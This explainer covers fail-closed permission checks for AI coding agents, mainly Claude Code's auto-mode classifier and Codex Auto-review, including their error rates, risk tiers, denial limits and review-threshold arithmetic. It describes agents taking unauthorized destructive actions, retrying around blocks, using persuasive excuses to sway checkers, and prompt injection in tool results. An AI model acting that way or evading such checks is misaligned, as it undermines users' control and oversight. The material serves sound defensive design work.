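# Fail-closed risk classification of AI agent actions

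## What does it mean for a risk classification to fail closed?

Fail-closed risk classification is a method for deciding which actions of an AI agent may run immediately and which must wait for review. A system fails closed if it blocks, holds or escalates an action whenever the classifier breaks down, returns no verdict or returns an uncertain one. It fails open if it lets the action run in those cases. Railway engineers built the fail-closed idea into signals in the 1870s, and computer scientists wrote it down as a principle of access control a century later.

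*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons about it with some independence and acts toward goals that a user has set. Agents run commands, change files, send messages and spend money, so a user can't avoid the effects of a mistake by disregarding it, as they could with a chatbot's wrong answer. In one of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues examined, a user asked an agent to clean up a computer desktop and lost a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible step limits the corrections available later, so the harm from that step includes everything that follows from it.

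### One action on its way to review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the permission system in the company's coding agent, describes a case in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Programmers keep branches on their own machines and often keep copies on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

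That command is an action, meaning one step that an agent proposes to carry out. Choosing a command does not give the model permission to run it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, where the model proposes an action and a separate part of the system must decide whether it is authorized. The rule or model that makes this decision is the trigger. It can be a fixed list of permitted commands, or it can include a checker, an AI model separate from the agent that approves or blocks the agent's proposals.

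Many triggers sort actions into risk tiers that determine how much review each action gets. Under the baseline in AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, read-only operations can proceed without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer's approval, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Actions in the upper tiers get heavy review, meaning that a person or a slower, more careful model spends significant time checking them before they run.

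Anthropic's checker would block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The company has since turned this checker on by default for most subscribers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

### Two errors and four rates

A trigger can go wrong in two ways.

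| | The action runs | The trigger stops or holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorized action | Miss | Correct stop |
| Acceptable action | Correct pass | False block |

The same command can belong in either row, depending on the authorization scope, which is the set of objects and operations the user has permitted. Deleting the shared branches is unauthorized if the user wanted only local branches gone, but stopping the command is a false block if the user meant the branches on the server. The scope cannot be determined from the text of the command.

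The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of harmful or unauthorized actions that a trigger lets through. The false-block rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of acceptable actions that it stops or holds. Anthropic measured both for a two-stage checker. A fast first stage missed 6.6% of 52 real dangerous actions and falsely blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecked the actions the first had flagged, which cut the false-block rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. That miss rate is uncertain because the sample is small. With about nine misses in 52 actions, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

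A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful actions put before that reviewer that the reviewer stops. It differs from the trigger's own success, since a reviewer never sees what the trigger waves through. The two combine by multiplication:

share of harmful actions stopped = (1 − trigger's miss rate) × reviewer's catch rate

In Anthropic's figures, the first stage sends 93.4% of dangerous actions to the second, and the full system stops 83%, so the second stage catches about 89% of those it receives. A weak stage makes the system miss many dangerous actions, even when the other stage is perfect.

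The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful. Anthropic's data doesn't show it, because the company assembled the data by hand. The set of dangerous actions is small because an agent first has to attempt something dangerous in a real session. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 10,000 actions, the two-stage checker would stop about 8 of the 10 harmful ones and about 40 acceptable ones, so about one stop in six would be justified. The fast stage alone would stop 9 harmful actions and about 850 acceptable ones, so about one stop in 90 would be justified.

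This arithmetic leads to alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many, most of them needless. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone does not prove inattention, because careful users would also accept most prompts if most of the actions were harmless.

### Permission has to be granted

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the underlying principle its classic form in a 1975 survey of how computers protect stored information. They called it fail-safe defaults and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. A system that follows the principle denies access unless its designers have specified a condition that grants it, so it blocks a command that nobody anticipated. A system that allows access unless a specified condition forbids it would run the same command.

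Saltzer and Schroeder had two reasons for preferring permissions. The first is that some objects in any large system get too little thought, and a default of no access is safer for those. The second is that a bug in a mechanism that grants access tends to shut out a legitimate user, who notices quickly, whereas a bug in one that refuses access tends to let somebody in, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

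The point about noticing applies only partly to agents. When Anthropic's checker blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way, so a needless block may cause just one retry that the user never notices. Unless its operator counts the blocks, a trigger could stay too strict for a long time without anyone complaining.

Railway signals illustrate the principle. The American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922) describes an automatic signal that the engineer William Robinson installed at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, in 1870. Passing wheels pressed a lever that closed an electrical circuit, and the current set the signal to danger. Without current the signal showed all clear, so a broken wire or a dead battery gave every following train an all clear, regardless of what was on the line ahead.

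Robinson's design of 1872 reversed the roles. Current runs continuously through the rails and energizes a magnet, and the magnet keeps the signal at safety. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles short-circuit the current, the magnet lets go, and a counterweight throws the signal to danger. A dead battery has the same effect as a train. The design also covers a case that had defeated the earlier one, in which a train broke in two and its front half reset the signal while the rear half still blocked the track. Any pair of wheels left on the rails now holds the signal at danger. (Robinson called this a closed circuit, but "closed" there describes the electrical loop and has nothing to do with failing closed.)

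In a fail-closed system, an agent's action runs only if approval arrives. In every other case, including when there is no response, the action waits.

### Where the doubt comes from

People use "fail closed" for three different situations, and a system can be strict in one while it is lax in another.

Sometimes the check breaks or gives no verdict because the checker's server times out, its reply is unreadable, or the human reviewer is unavailable. Software can recognize a timeout without judging risk, so the designer only has to choose what happens next. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or to management, or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, applies the same rule to incomplete requests. If a field is missing, ambiguous or inconsistent with the robot's state,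 the system rejects the action or asks for clarification. It may not silently replace an unknown object with the nearest known one.

An action can also be of a kind that the rule-writers did not foresee. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the system applies its prohibitions first, then its permissions, and sends any action that neither list covers to a person. This last category matters because there are many new actions, more than any rule-writer has considered. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

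Broad permissions can unintentionally empty the leftover category. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python script. For those users, an unforeseen command would count as permitted. Anthropic's automatic mode suspends such rules for this reason.

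The hardest case is a verdict that the trigger returns with low confidence. The branch deletion is an example, because the checker works and rules about deletion exist, but it is unclear what the user meant. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, includes tasks with no attacker, only harmless requests that are vague, urgent or linked to irreversible effects. The agent fails if it resolves the uncertainty by guessing. *CAGE-1* (2026), an evaluation scheme for business agents, lists more reasons for doubt, including absent authority, conflicting sources, stale memory and incomplete audit evidence.

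A fail-closed rule works only if its trigger detects the doubt. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but then accepted something in the conversation as consent when the user's words did not cover the action. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes) does not authorize overwriting a shared project's history. Rounding down, or placing a doubtful case in a lower risk class than the evidence warrants, keeps a strict default from applying because the case no longer looks doubtful.

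### What happens to a stopped action

"Closed" leaves open what the system does next. For the branch deletion there are three possibilities.

- The trigger can refuse. The command does not run, and the agent may come back with something narrower, such as a read-only list of the branches it would delete. Refusal is quick and needs nobody's attention, but an agent can run into the same wall repeatedly. Anthropic stops the agent after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total and turns to the user. If the session has no user to ask, the process ends.
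- The trigger can hold the action for a person. The user sees the list of branches and can say whether the shared ones should go, which no rereading of the original request could establish. The price is delay, plus a little of the attention that the next request will need.
- The trigger can send the action to a more careful checker. This takes seconds and spares the user, but the second checker works from the same ambiguous request. It can reason longer about the words "clean up old branches" without learning what the user had in mind.

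The choice should therefore depend on what information is missing. If a quick checker lacked time to work out what a long command does, a slower one may be able to. If the user's intention is missing, only the user can supply it.

Escalating a case to a person or a second checker can also fail, since the person may not answer and the checker may crash. The process stays fail-closed only if the action is blocked when the last reviewer doesn't respond. AWS warns against approval steps without a time limit, which leave an agent waiting indefinitely. Such a wait blocks the action in practice, but nobody has decided to refuse it, and the agent cannot look for another approach.

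### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Electric door locks show why failing closed is not always safe. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) explains that a "fail safe" lock unlocks when it loses power, while a "fail secure" lock stays locked. A locksmith would therefore call Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default "fail secure." A fail-secure lock protects a room's contents during a power cut, but it can trap people in a fire if it also blocks the way out.

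Building rules deal with this by treating each hazard separately. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, the American workplace standard, requires self-closing fire doors at the openings into an exit. It also bans any device on an exit door that could restrict escape if the device fails. The fire code quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *Electric Locks Should Be Tied Into the Fire System* requires doors to unlock "in the direction of egress" when power is lost. One door can therefore shut against flames, stay locked to outsiders and open for anyone leaving. A designer of triggers also has to treat each hazard separately, because blocking is a sensible default when an agent tries to delete data but a poor one when it tries to revoke a stolen password.

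Attackers can also exploit strict defaults. The threat model in *AuthGuard-R* includes an adversary who uses false warnings to stop a robot, delay it or trap it in a loop without making it do anything unsafe.

Halting an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. CLI Agent Spec's *Partial Failure & Atomicity* describes a four-step database migration, which transfers stored data into a new structure. The tool makes a backup, changes the structure of the database, and then fails while moving the data because the disk is full. The agent detects that the command failed but not how far it got, so it starts again, applies the structural change a second time, and causes a new error. A trigger that halted the agent between changing the structure and moving the data would leave the database in the same half-converted state.

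Halting an agent also does not recall actions already under way. A tianpan.co (2026) post on cancelling agents notes that an email may already be queued, or a request to another company's service in transit, when the stop arrives. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications firm whose software agent kept dispatching repair technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Halting the agent did not bring back the technicians already on the road. Undoing the work can also cause problems. *Planarian* (2026) notes that if an agent has updated a remote database and written a local report about the update, reversing only the report leaves the two inconsistent.

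One remedy is to ask before the first consequential step and to judge the whole sequence as a unit. Another is to make the work safe to abandon. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies a database idea: a unit of work takes effect only after validation, so the system can discard a failed unit without changing what it has already committed. *Cordon* (2026) delays irreversible effects until it can check the task as a whole. In its tests, the median rollback took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent resumed correctly in all 15 trials. Both approaches work only when effects can be delayed. An agent that needs a supplier's reply to continue has to send the message first, and stopping after that leaves the supplier with an order that nobody is following up.

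## How do deployed agents decide which actions need review?

A coding agent can propose thousands of actions in an afternoon, too many for anyone to review each one carefully. Deployed products therefore apply several kinds of trigger in sequence. Triggers that need little compute, such as lists of commands, settle most actions, and only the rest go to a checker or a person.

### Lists and boundaries

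The simplest trigger compares a proposed command with lists that someone wrote in advance. In Claude Code, a rule can forbid a command, force a question to the user, or allow the command, and the program applies the rules in that order. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, points out that a more specific rule gets no priority, so a user who forbids a whole family of commands cannot then allow one member of it. Codex, the coding agent from OpenAI, matches rules against the opening words of a command. If several rules match, the strictest one applies, according to a post in the forum thread *How do you guys work with Codex in auto-approval mode?*

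OpenAI (2026) published part of the Codex configuration that its own engineers use. Codex may read pull requests and inspect running services without asking. It may also contact expected internet domains on a list, but it is blocked from contacting a public text-sharing site. Any unfamiliar domain needs approval, so the list fails closed.

Lists classify commands by their wording, which is a poor guide to what a command does. For example, "git push" normally uploads a programmer's work to the server, but with one extra option it deletes a branch there. A rule that allows every command beginning with "git push" also allows the deletion.

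A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits the files and networks a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default read files, edit the project folder and run commands in it, but has no network access. A command that needs more access has to wait for approval. These limits apply however the command is worded, so the sandbox blocks an upload hidden in a script just as it blocks an explicit one.

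Crossing the boundary is only weak evidence of danger. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) note in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the actions held at the boundary are often mundane network calls or simple Python scripts. The boundary also doesn't stop harmful actions inside it, such as a command that deletes a day of uncommitted work in the project folder.

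### Scores and tiers

Other triggers rate an action by its properties, chiefly how reversible it is, how far its effects reach and how sensitive the data is. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* defines three tiers from impact and reversibility:

- Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and they simply run.
- Notify actions carry medium risk. They also run, but an operator learns of them.
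- Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and they wait for a person's explicit approval.

The notify tier can help people repair a mistake sooner but can't prevent one, so it does not count as heavy review. The approve tier's criteria are joined by "or", so read literally, they require approval for even a trivial email, because a sent email is irreversible. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway that every action must pass through, with an automatic filter that removes clear policy violations first. Reviewers should then see only the ambiguous cases.

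OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, uses analyzers that rate an action's risk as low, medium, high or unknown. By default, the user must confirm actions rated unknown. When several analyzers rate the same action, the worst rating applies. If a pattern-matcher rates a command high and a language model rates it low, the command is treated as high risk. This rule lowers the miss rate but raises the false-block rate, because one analyzer is enough to hold an action.

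Data sensitivity depends on the destination as well as the content. Code that belongs in a team's private repository should not end up in a public one, so Claude Code now determines whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs, according to Anthropic.

### Running totals

A review trigger that judges each action on its own can miss harm that builds up over several actions. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) gives the example of a planted log entry that repeatedly prompts an agent to restart a service. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

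The RATION system starts by drawing up a policy for the task. A language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as a named email recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a maximum of three emails. It also assigns the task to a category. Each category has a list of permitted tools and three thresholds, for the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold is set at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs in the category.

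Ordinary code then enforces the policy. An action that breaks one of the user's limits, or uses a tool outside the list, is a hard violation and does not run. An action that crosses a threshold is only held while the system prompts the agent to reconsider. After each intervention, the threshold rises to 1.5 times its previous value, so a threshold of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, then about 68. The thresholds therefore slow a persistent agent, but it can get past all of them.

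That leniency matters because a fixed cap would end many legitimate tasks. A 95th-percentile threshold interrupts about one harmless run in 20, and with three thresholds the share could approach one in seven. On DTap, the hardest of four security benchmarks, Du and colleagues cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% without lowering the share of tasks the agent completed. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

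The design departs from the fail-closed principle when a request fits no category. Such a request gets access to every tool and the highest thresholds of any category, so the least familiar tasks have the loosest limits. Du and colleagues suggest that an interactive product could send policy violations to the user, which would suit those tasks better.

### The agent's own decision to ask

An agent can also stop on its own and ask the user a question. It may know something that an outside trigger cannot detect, for instance that it guessed which of two similarly named jobs the user meant. But a designer who relies on this trusts the same judgment that the trigger exists to check. Trębacz and colleagues argue that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, and they give this as a reason for making the decision in a separate model call.

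Turning on a checker can make an agent less likely to stop and ask the user questions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without clarifying questions unless the user's instructions explicitly rely on them. The checker then has to catch some misunderstandings that a question would have cleared up.

### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

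Auto mode combines most of these triggers. At launch it had three levels, and an action reached the checker only if neither of the first two had settled it.

1. A fixed list lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches. The user's own rules apply here too, apart from the broad ones that auto mode suspends.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder run without a check, because the user can review and reverse them through version control.
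3. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests, external tools, files outside the project and the creation of helper agents.

Anthropic has since tightened the first two levels. Changes to certain protected files, including the agent's own configuration, now go to the checker even if a user's rule allows them. So do commands that would delete a critical location, such as the user's home directory.

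The checker receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and tool results. Anthropic explains that the prose could contain a persuasive excuse that the checker might accept, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier, and that tool results can contain instructions an attacker planted in a file or web page. If a file tells the agent to send a project's passwords to an outside address, the checker never reads the file, but it can still see that the agent is uploading passwords and that the user never requested the upload.

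Anthropic's tests supported withholding the agent's messages and tool results from the checker. When they were included, the checker did worse on real cases of overeager behavior. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the checker then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the checker can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the agent may have looked up the name or made it up. A rule in the current version handles a similar gap by failing closed. The checker blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the folder's name is stored in a variable whose value it can't read. The agent can clear the block by retrying the command with the path written out.

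AWS gives the opposite advice for human reviewers and recommends showing them the agent's reasoning alongside the proposed action, an impact assessment and the task history. People may be able to use that reasoning without accepting it, but an excuse that leads a model to approve an action could also lead a hurried person to approve it.

The checker's instructions direct it to judge what a command does. It treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker evaluates the script. It first applies the blocking rules, then checks a short list of exceptions, and then considers what the user authorized. At launch it had more than 20 blocking rules, covering actions such as destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and a question such as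 "can we fix this?" does not count as an order.

The checker also enforces restrictions that the user states in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks uploads until a later message lifts the restriction. But the checker rereads the restriction from the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. The checker could then allow an action that the user had forbidden. A rule written outside the conversation avoids this risk.

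### What the second stage gives back

The checker has two stages. The first outputs only yes or no, and its prompt ends with the instruction to "err on the side of blocking". The second gets the same material, but its last instruction asks for careful reasoning. Because the two prompts are nearly identical, the system can reuse most of the processing from the first stage.

Besides the ordinary and overeager actions described earlier, Anthropic tested both stages at launch on synthetic data leaks.

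| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage allows about 95% of the ordinary actions that the first stage flagged, but also about one in nine of the dangerous ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, it prevents about 810 needless stops and lets through one more harmful action. That tradeoff is acceptable if the harmful action botches a file, but not if it destroys a production database.

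With only 52 cases, the size of this effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for the first stage's miss rate is roughly 2% to 17%, which overlaps the 9% to 30% interval for both stages together. The second stage can only raise the miss rate or leave it unchanged, because it can release actions but never adds a block. The leak test shows the same pattern on a much larger set, but its cases are synthetic.

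Two other weaknesses in the sample probably make the miss rates look too low. Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same overeager actions that it used to report the results. These actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterward, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a checker to spot.

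The checker ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 at launch, but it now runs on Sonnet 5 by default and has many more blocking rules. Independent tests, beginning with *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), used deliberately ambiguous requests, which are harder than ordinary traffic.

### How Codex's Auto-review works at the boundary

A Codex agent works inside a sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go outside it. Auto-review leaves the sandbox unchanged but has a second Codex agent decide on these requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the requests include shell commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and external tools that require approval. The second agent does not review commands that can run inside the sandbox.

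Claude Code and Codex differ in which deletions and uploads they review. When a shell command would delete project files, Claude Code sends it to a checker and looks up whether the folder holds unrecorded work before the checker decides. Codex can run the same command without review because the command affects only files inside the project folder. Codex reviews every upload by default, but a Claude Code user can set a rule that lets an upload through unchecked.

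The Codex checker also sees more than Claude Code's. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. The checker could use this material to find out where "job abc123" came from, but the material also exposes it to the agent's justifications and to text planted by an attacker. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They do not trace those failures to the extra material, so the two companies' results don't show which design is better.

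The checker rates the risk of each request and how clearly the user authorized it. OpenAI summarizes the published policy for the four risk levels as follows.

| Risk rating | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The action can run if the rest of the policy allows it |
| High | The action can run only with enough authorization from the user and no rule against it |
| Critical | The checker denies the action |

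The first version of the checker used a single risk score and approved a request only if the score was below 80. OpenAI added it to Codex in March 2026 with the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*. Separate ratings let the checker distinguish a dangerous action that the user asked for from the same action taken on the agent's own initiative.

A lot hangs on the line between medium and high, because a high rating brings in the requirement for enough authorization. The scale has no "unknown" level like the one in OpenHands, so the checker has to give a doubtful action one of the four ratings. If it settles on medium, the action can run even though the user never clearly asked for it. (A verdict that never arrives is a separate matter, and Codex does not run the action in that case.)

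Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the checker, which approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests, so in this example Auto-review cut interruptions from 720 to 3, a factor of 240. The ratio depends on how restrictive the user makes the sandbox.

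These counts measure interruptions, not harm. Nobody reports how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, or whether any of the 9,280 unreviewed actions did damage. In a related test, the checker approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. The remaining 0.9% would be false blocks if the users were always right, but people who approve almost everything will sometimes approve a bad request, which the checker may have been right to block.

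Trębacz and colleagues relied largely on synthetic cases for harmful actions. The checker caught 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for attacks fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say most of the extra misses were too minor to block and that researchers often agreed.

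The 90.3% is higher than the 83% that Claude Code's checker stopped at launch, but one figure comes from synthetic cases and the other from real ones, so the difference is weak evidence about which product is safer. Both figures also leave out harmful actions that never reach the checker. If a quarter of harmful actions took place inside the Codex sandbox, a 90.3% catch rate at the boundary would stop only 68% of the total.

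### What happens after repeated denials

A denied agent often tries again, and each attempt gives the checker another chance to err. If a checker missed 17% of attempts independently, an agent that tried four variations of a dangerous command would get at least one through about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a checker tends to judge similar commands alike. Even so, both products limit the number of denials.

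Claude Code counts blocked actions toward two limits, 3 in a row and 20 in a session, and any allowed action resets only the first count. According to OpenAI, Codex ends the agent's current turn (its work on the latest user message) after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

Codex's second limit, 10 denials within 50 reviews, catches a burst of denials sooner, while Claude Code's, 20 denials in total, also catches denials that are spread out. If a checker repeatedly denies two requests and then approves one, Codex stops the agent at the 14th review and Claude Code turns to the user at the 29th. If it denies every sixth request, Claude Code turns to the user at the 120th review, but Codex never stops the agent, because no run of 50 reviews contains more than 9 denials. Ordinary false blocks should seldom trigger either limit. At Claude Code's launch rate of 0.4%,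 it would take about 5,000 ordinary actions to produce 20 false blocks.

In the version that Anthropic documented in September 2026, Claude Code no longer ends a session with no user present when the session reaches a limit. The blocked action still does not run, but the agent keeps working. This allows a long unattended job to continue after a string of false blocks, but it also allows an agent to keep looking for a way around a correct block.

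The products also differ in how much a user's override counts. In Claude Code, the user can open a list of recent denials and retry one with manual approval. In Codex, the user can approve one exact action for one retry, but the request goes back to the checker, which considers the approval and can still refuse. Anthropic's checker is similarly designed not to approve leaks of code or secrets, even at the user's request, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

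### Agents that use a browser or a desktop

An agent that operates a screen acts through clicks and keystrokes, which are harder to classify than commands. A shell command names an operation, but a click at a given point on the screen might place an order or cancel one, depending on what is displayed there.

Codex and Claude Code both decide what needs review partly by website or application. When Codex wants to open a new website in a browser, the request can go to Auto-review. When it wants to control a desktop application, the request still goes to the user. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's browser extension can visit trusted internal sites and addresses that the user named, and the checker blocks browser actions that could send page content or login data to another site. Approval for a whole site is a coarse trigger because it does not distinguish reading a shop's pages from buying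 something there.

### Which mode is the default

Many people never change the default mode, so it largely determines who reviews an agent's actions. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen something else. Anthropic announced in an October 22 update that most of its other Claude apps would have the same default on those plans starting the following week.

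In August, Anthropic said it planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise plans and for access through outside cloud providers too. Its September documentation still listed manual approval as the default for both, and for unattended runs. In its October update, the company promised to email Enterprise administrators before any such change.

Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, and Auto-review runs only if the user or an organization selects it. Trębacz and colleagues report that by April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed.

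### The branch deletion in both products

When a user asks Claude Code in auto mode to "clean up old branches", the agent can list the branches without a check because listing changes nothing. Auto mode then applies the user's own rules to the deletion command. If the user has previously allowed every command that begins with "git push", the deletion matches that rule and runs immediately, without going to the checker. Auto mode suspends rules that permit arbitrary code, but this rule is too narrow to be suspended.

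If no rule matches, the command goes to the checker. The first stage is instructed to err toward blocking, so it should flag a mass deletion. The second stage receives the request and the command but not the list of branches that the agent got back, so it cannot determine which branches are abandoned or whose they are. One of its rules prohibits deleting things that the agent did not create and the user did not name. A general request to clean up does not name any branches, so the second stage blocks the command. In most sessions the agent now receives only the fixed message "Blocked by classifier", without an explanation, so it must infer that it should show the user the list. If the user then names the branches, the deletion is authorized.

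In Codex, the sandbox stops the deletion first, regardless of who owns the branches, so it treats the harmless and harmful readings of the request alike. Deleting branches on the server needs network access, which is off. Deleting the copies on the user's machine would also need approval, because the sandbox makes the folder that stores a project's history read-only.

By default, the user receives the approval request and can clarify what they meant. With Auto-review on, the checker decides instead. It may see the list of branches and can check whether their contents survive elsewhere, so it has better evidence about the damage than Claude Code's checker. If it rates the deletion high-risk, the vague request probably isn't enough authorization, and the agent has to find a safer action or ask. If it rates the deletion medium-risk, perhaps because the branches look old, the policy can let it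 run. Under AWS's tiers, an irreversible deletion requires a person's approval however old the branches look.

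## Where should the line sit when the risk is uncertain?

A review takes time even when the action is harmless, so every trigger needs a line below which actions run without review. The line's position depends on the chance p that the action is harmful, the loss L if a harmful action runs, the reviewer's catch rate r, and the cost c of one review, including the delay.

If the action runs without review, the expected loss is p × L. If it goes to review, the operator pays c and still loses p × L × (1 − r) on average, because the reviewer misses some harmful actions. Review is the cheaper choice when c + p × L × (1 − r) is less than p × L, which simplifies to

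p × L × r > c

The line sits at p = c / (L × r), where p is the probability that the action is harmful, c is the cost of a review, L is the loss if a harmful action runs, and r is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches. Suppose a mistaken command would destroy $100,000 of data and a review takes $5 of an engineer's time. If the reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions, the line is 5 / 80,000, or 1 in 16,000. An operator who is 99.99% sure the command is safe should still have it reviewed, because the remaining 1 in 10,000 risk is above the line.

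With a measured catch rate of 13.6% (see review quality), the line moves to a risk of about 1 in 2,700. Fewer actions are worth reviewing because each review prevents less harm, but the actions that now skip review are as dangerous as before. At a risk of 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is $20, and a $5 review would save only $2.72 of it.

The line also depends heavily on L, the loss from the worst outcome. If a badly worded email would lose at most $100 of goodwill, the 80% reviewer is worth using only when the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 16. The review cost, c, should include the reviewer's false blocks. A reviewer who wrongly refuses 1 in 100 good actions, losing $1,000 each time, adds about $10 to the average cost of a review.

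Some losses can't reasonably be given a price. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) counts refunds and wasted staff time as costs, but it sets a maximum probability for harms such as severe clinical errors and leaks of sensitive personal data. Savings elsewhere can't make up for exceeding that limit. Applied to a single action, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would rule out any action with a risk above 1 in 20,000 before review, even if a reviewer would catch 80% of harmful actions.

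### When to block outright

Blocking needs its own line because it has a different cost. Let B be the value lost by blocking a good action. Blocking loses (1 − p) × B on average and running loses p × L, so without a reviewer the operator should block when

p > B / (B + L)

If B is $1,000 and L is still $100,000, the blocking line is 1 in 101, about 160 times the review line for the 80% reviewer. A trigger that uses one line for both blocking and review will block far too much or review far too little.

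When a reviewer is available, review beats blocking as long as p is below (B − c) / (B + L × (1 − r)). The same figures then give three zones:

| | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Below 1 in 16,000 | Below about 1 in 2,700 |
| Review | From 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 21 | From about 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 88 |
| Block | Above about 1 in 21 | Above about 1 in 88 |

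A weak reviewer shrinks the middle zone from both ends. If the agent can easily find another route, so that a block costs only $10, the zone disappears for the 13.6% reviewer. Blocking then becomes better than running the action at a risk of about 1 in 10,000, well below the risk at which that reviewer is worth the $5.

### When the probability is only a range

In practice, a trigger can seldom estimate p to within a factor of ten. Suppose its estimate is only that a command's risk lies between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the line is 1 in 16,000. A fail-closed trigger lets a command run only if the risk is known to be below the line, so it must use the top of the range. Here the top is 1 in 10,000, which is above the line, so the command goes to review.

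The strict rule leads to the same choice here as minimax loss, under which the operator chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Minimax regret is less strict. Under it, the operator works out how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight, and chooses the option with the smallest such gap. For run versus review, this means comparing the midpoint of the range with the line. An operator who can assign weights to the values in the range can use the weighted average instead, which minimizes expected loss if the weights are right.

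| Rule | Value of p used | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed, or minimax loss | 1 in 10,000 | Review |
| Minimax regret | About 1 in 20,000 | Run |
| Average, with 10% weight on the top and 90% on the bottom | About 1 in 92,000 | Run |

The strict rule is hard to defend on cost in this example, because a needless review wastes up to $4.92, while running the command costs at most $3 more than reviewing it. But if the top of the range rises to 1 in 1,000, running the command could cost $75 more than reviewing it, and all three rules result in review. When the bottom of the range is near zero, the strict rule and minimax regret give different results only if the top is between one and two times the line.

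The average has two weaknesses for agents. Its errors cancel out over thousands of actions only if they are independent, but a trigger that underrates one kind of script will underrate it every time. Attackers will also look for actions the trigger underrates, so the average over ordinary traffic is the wrong figure for hostile traffic.

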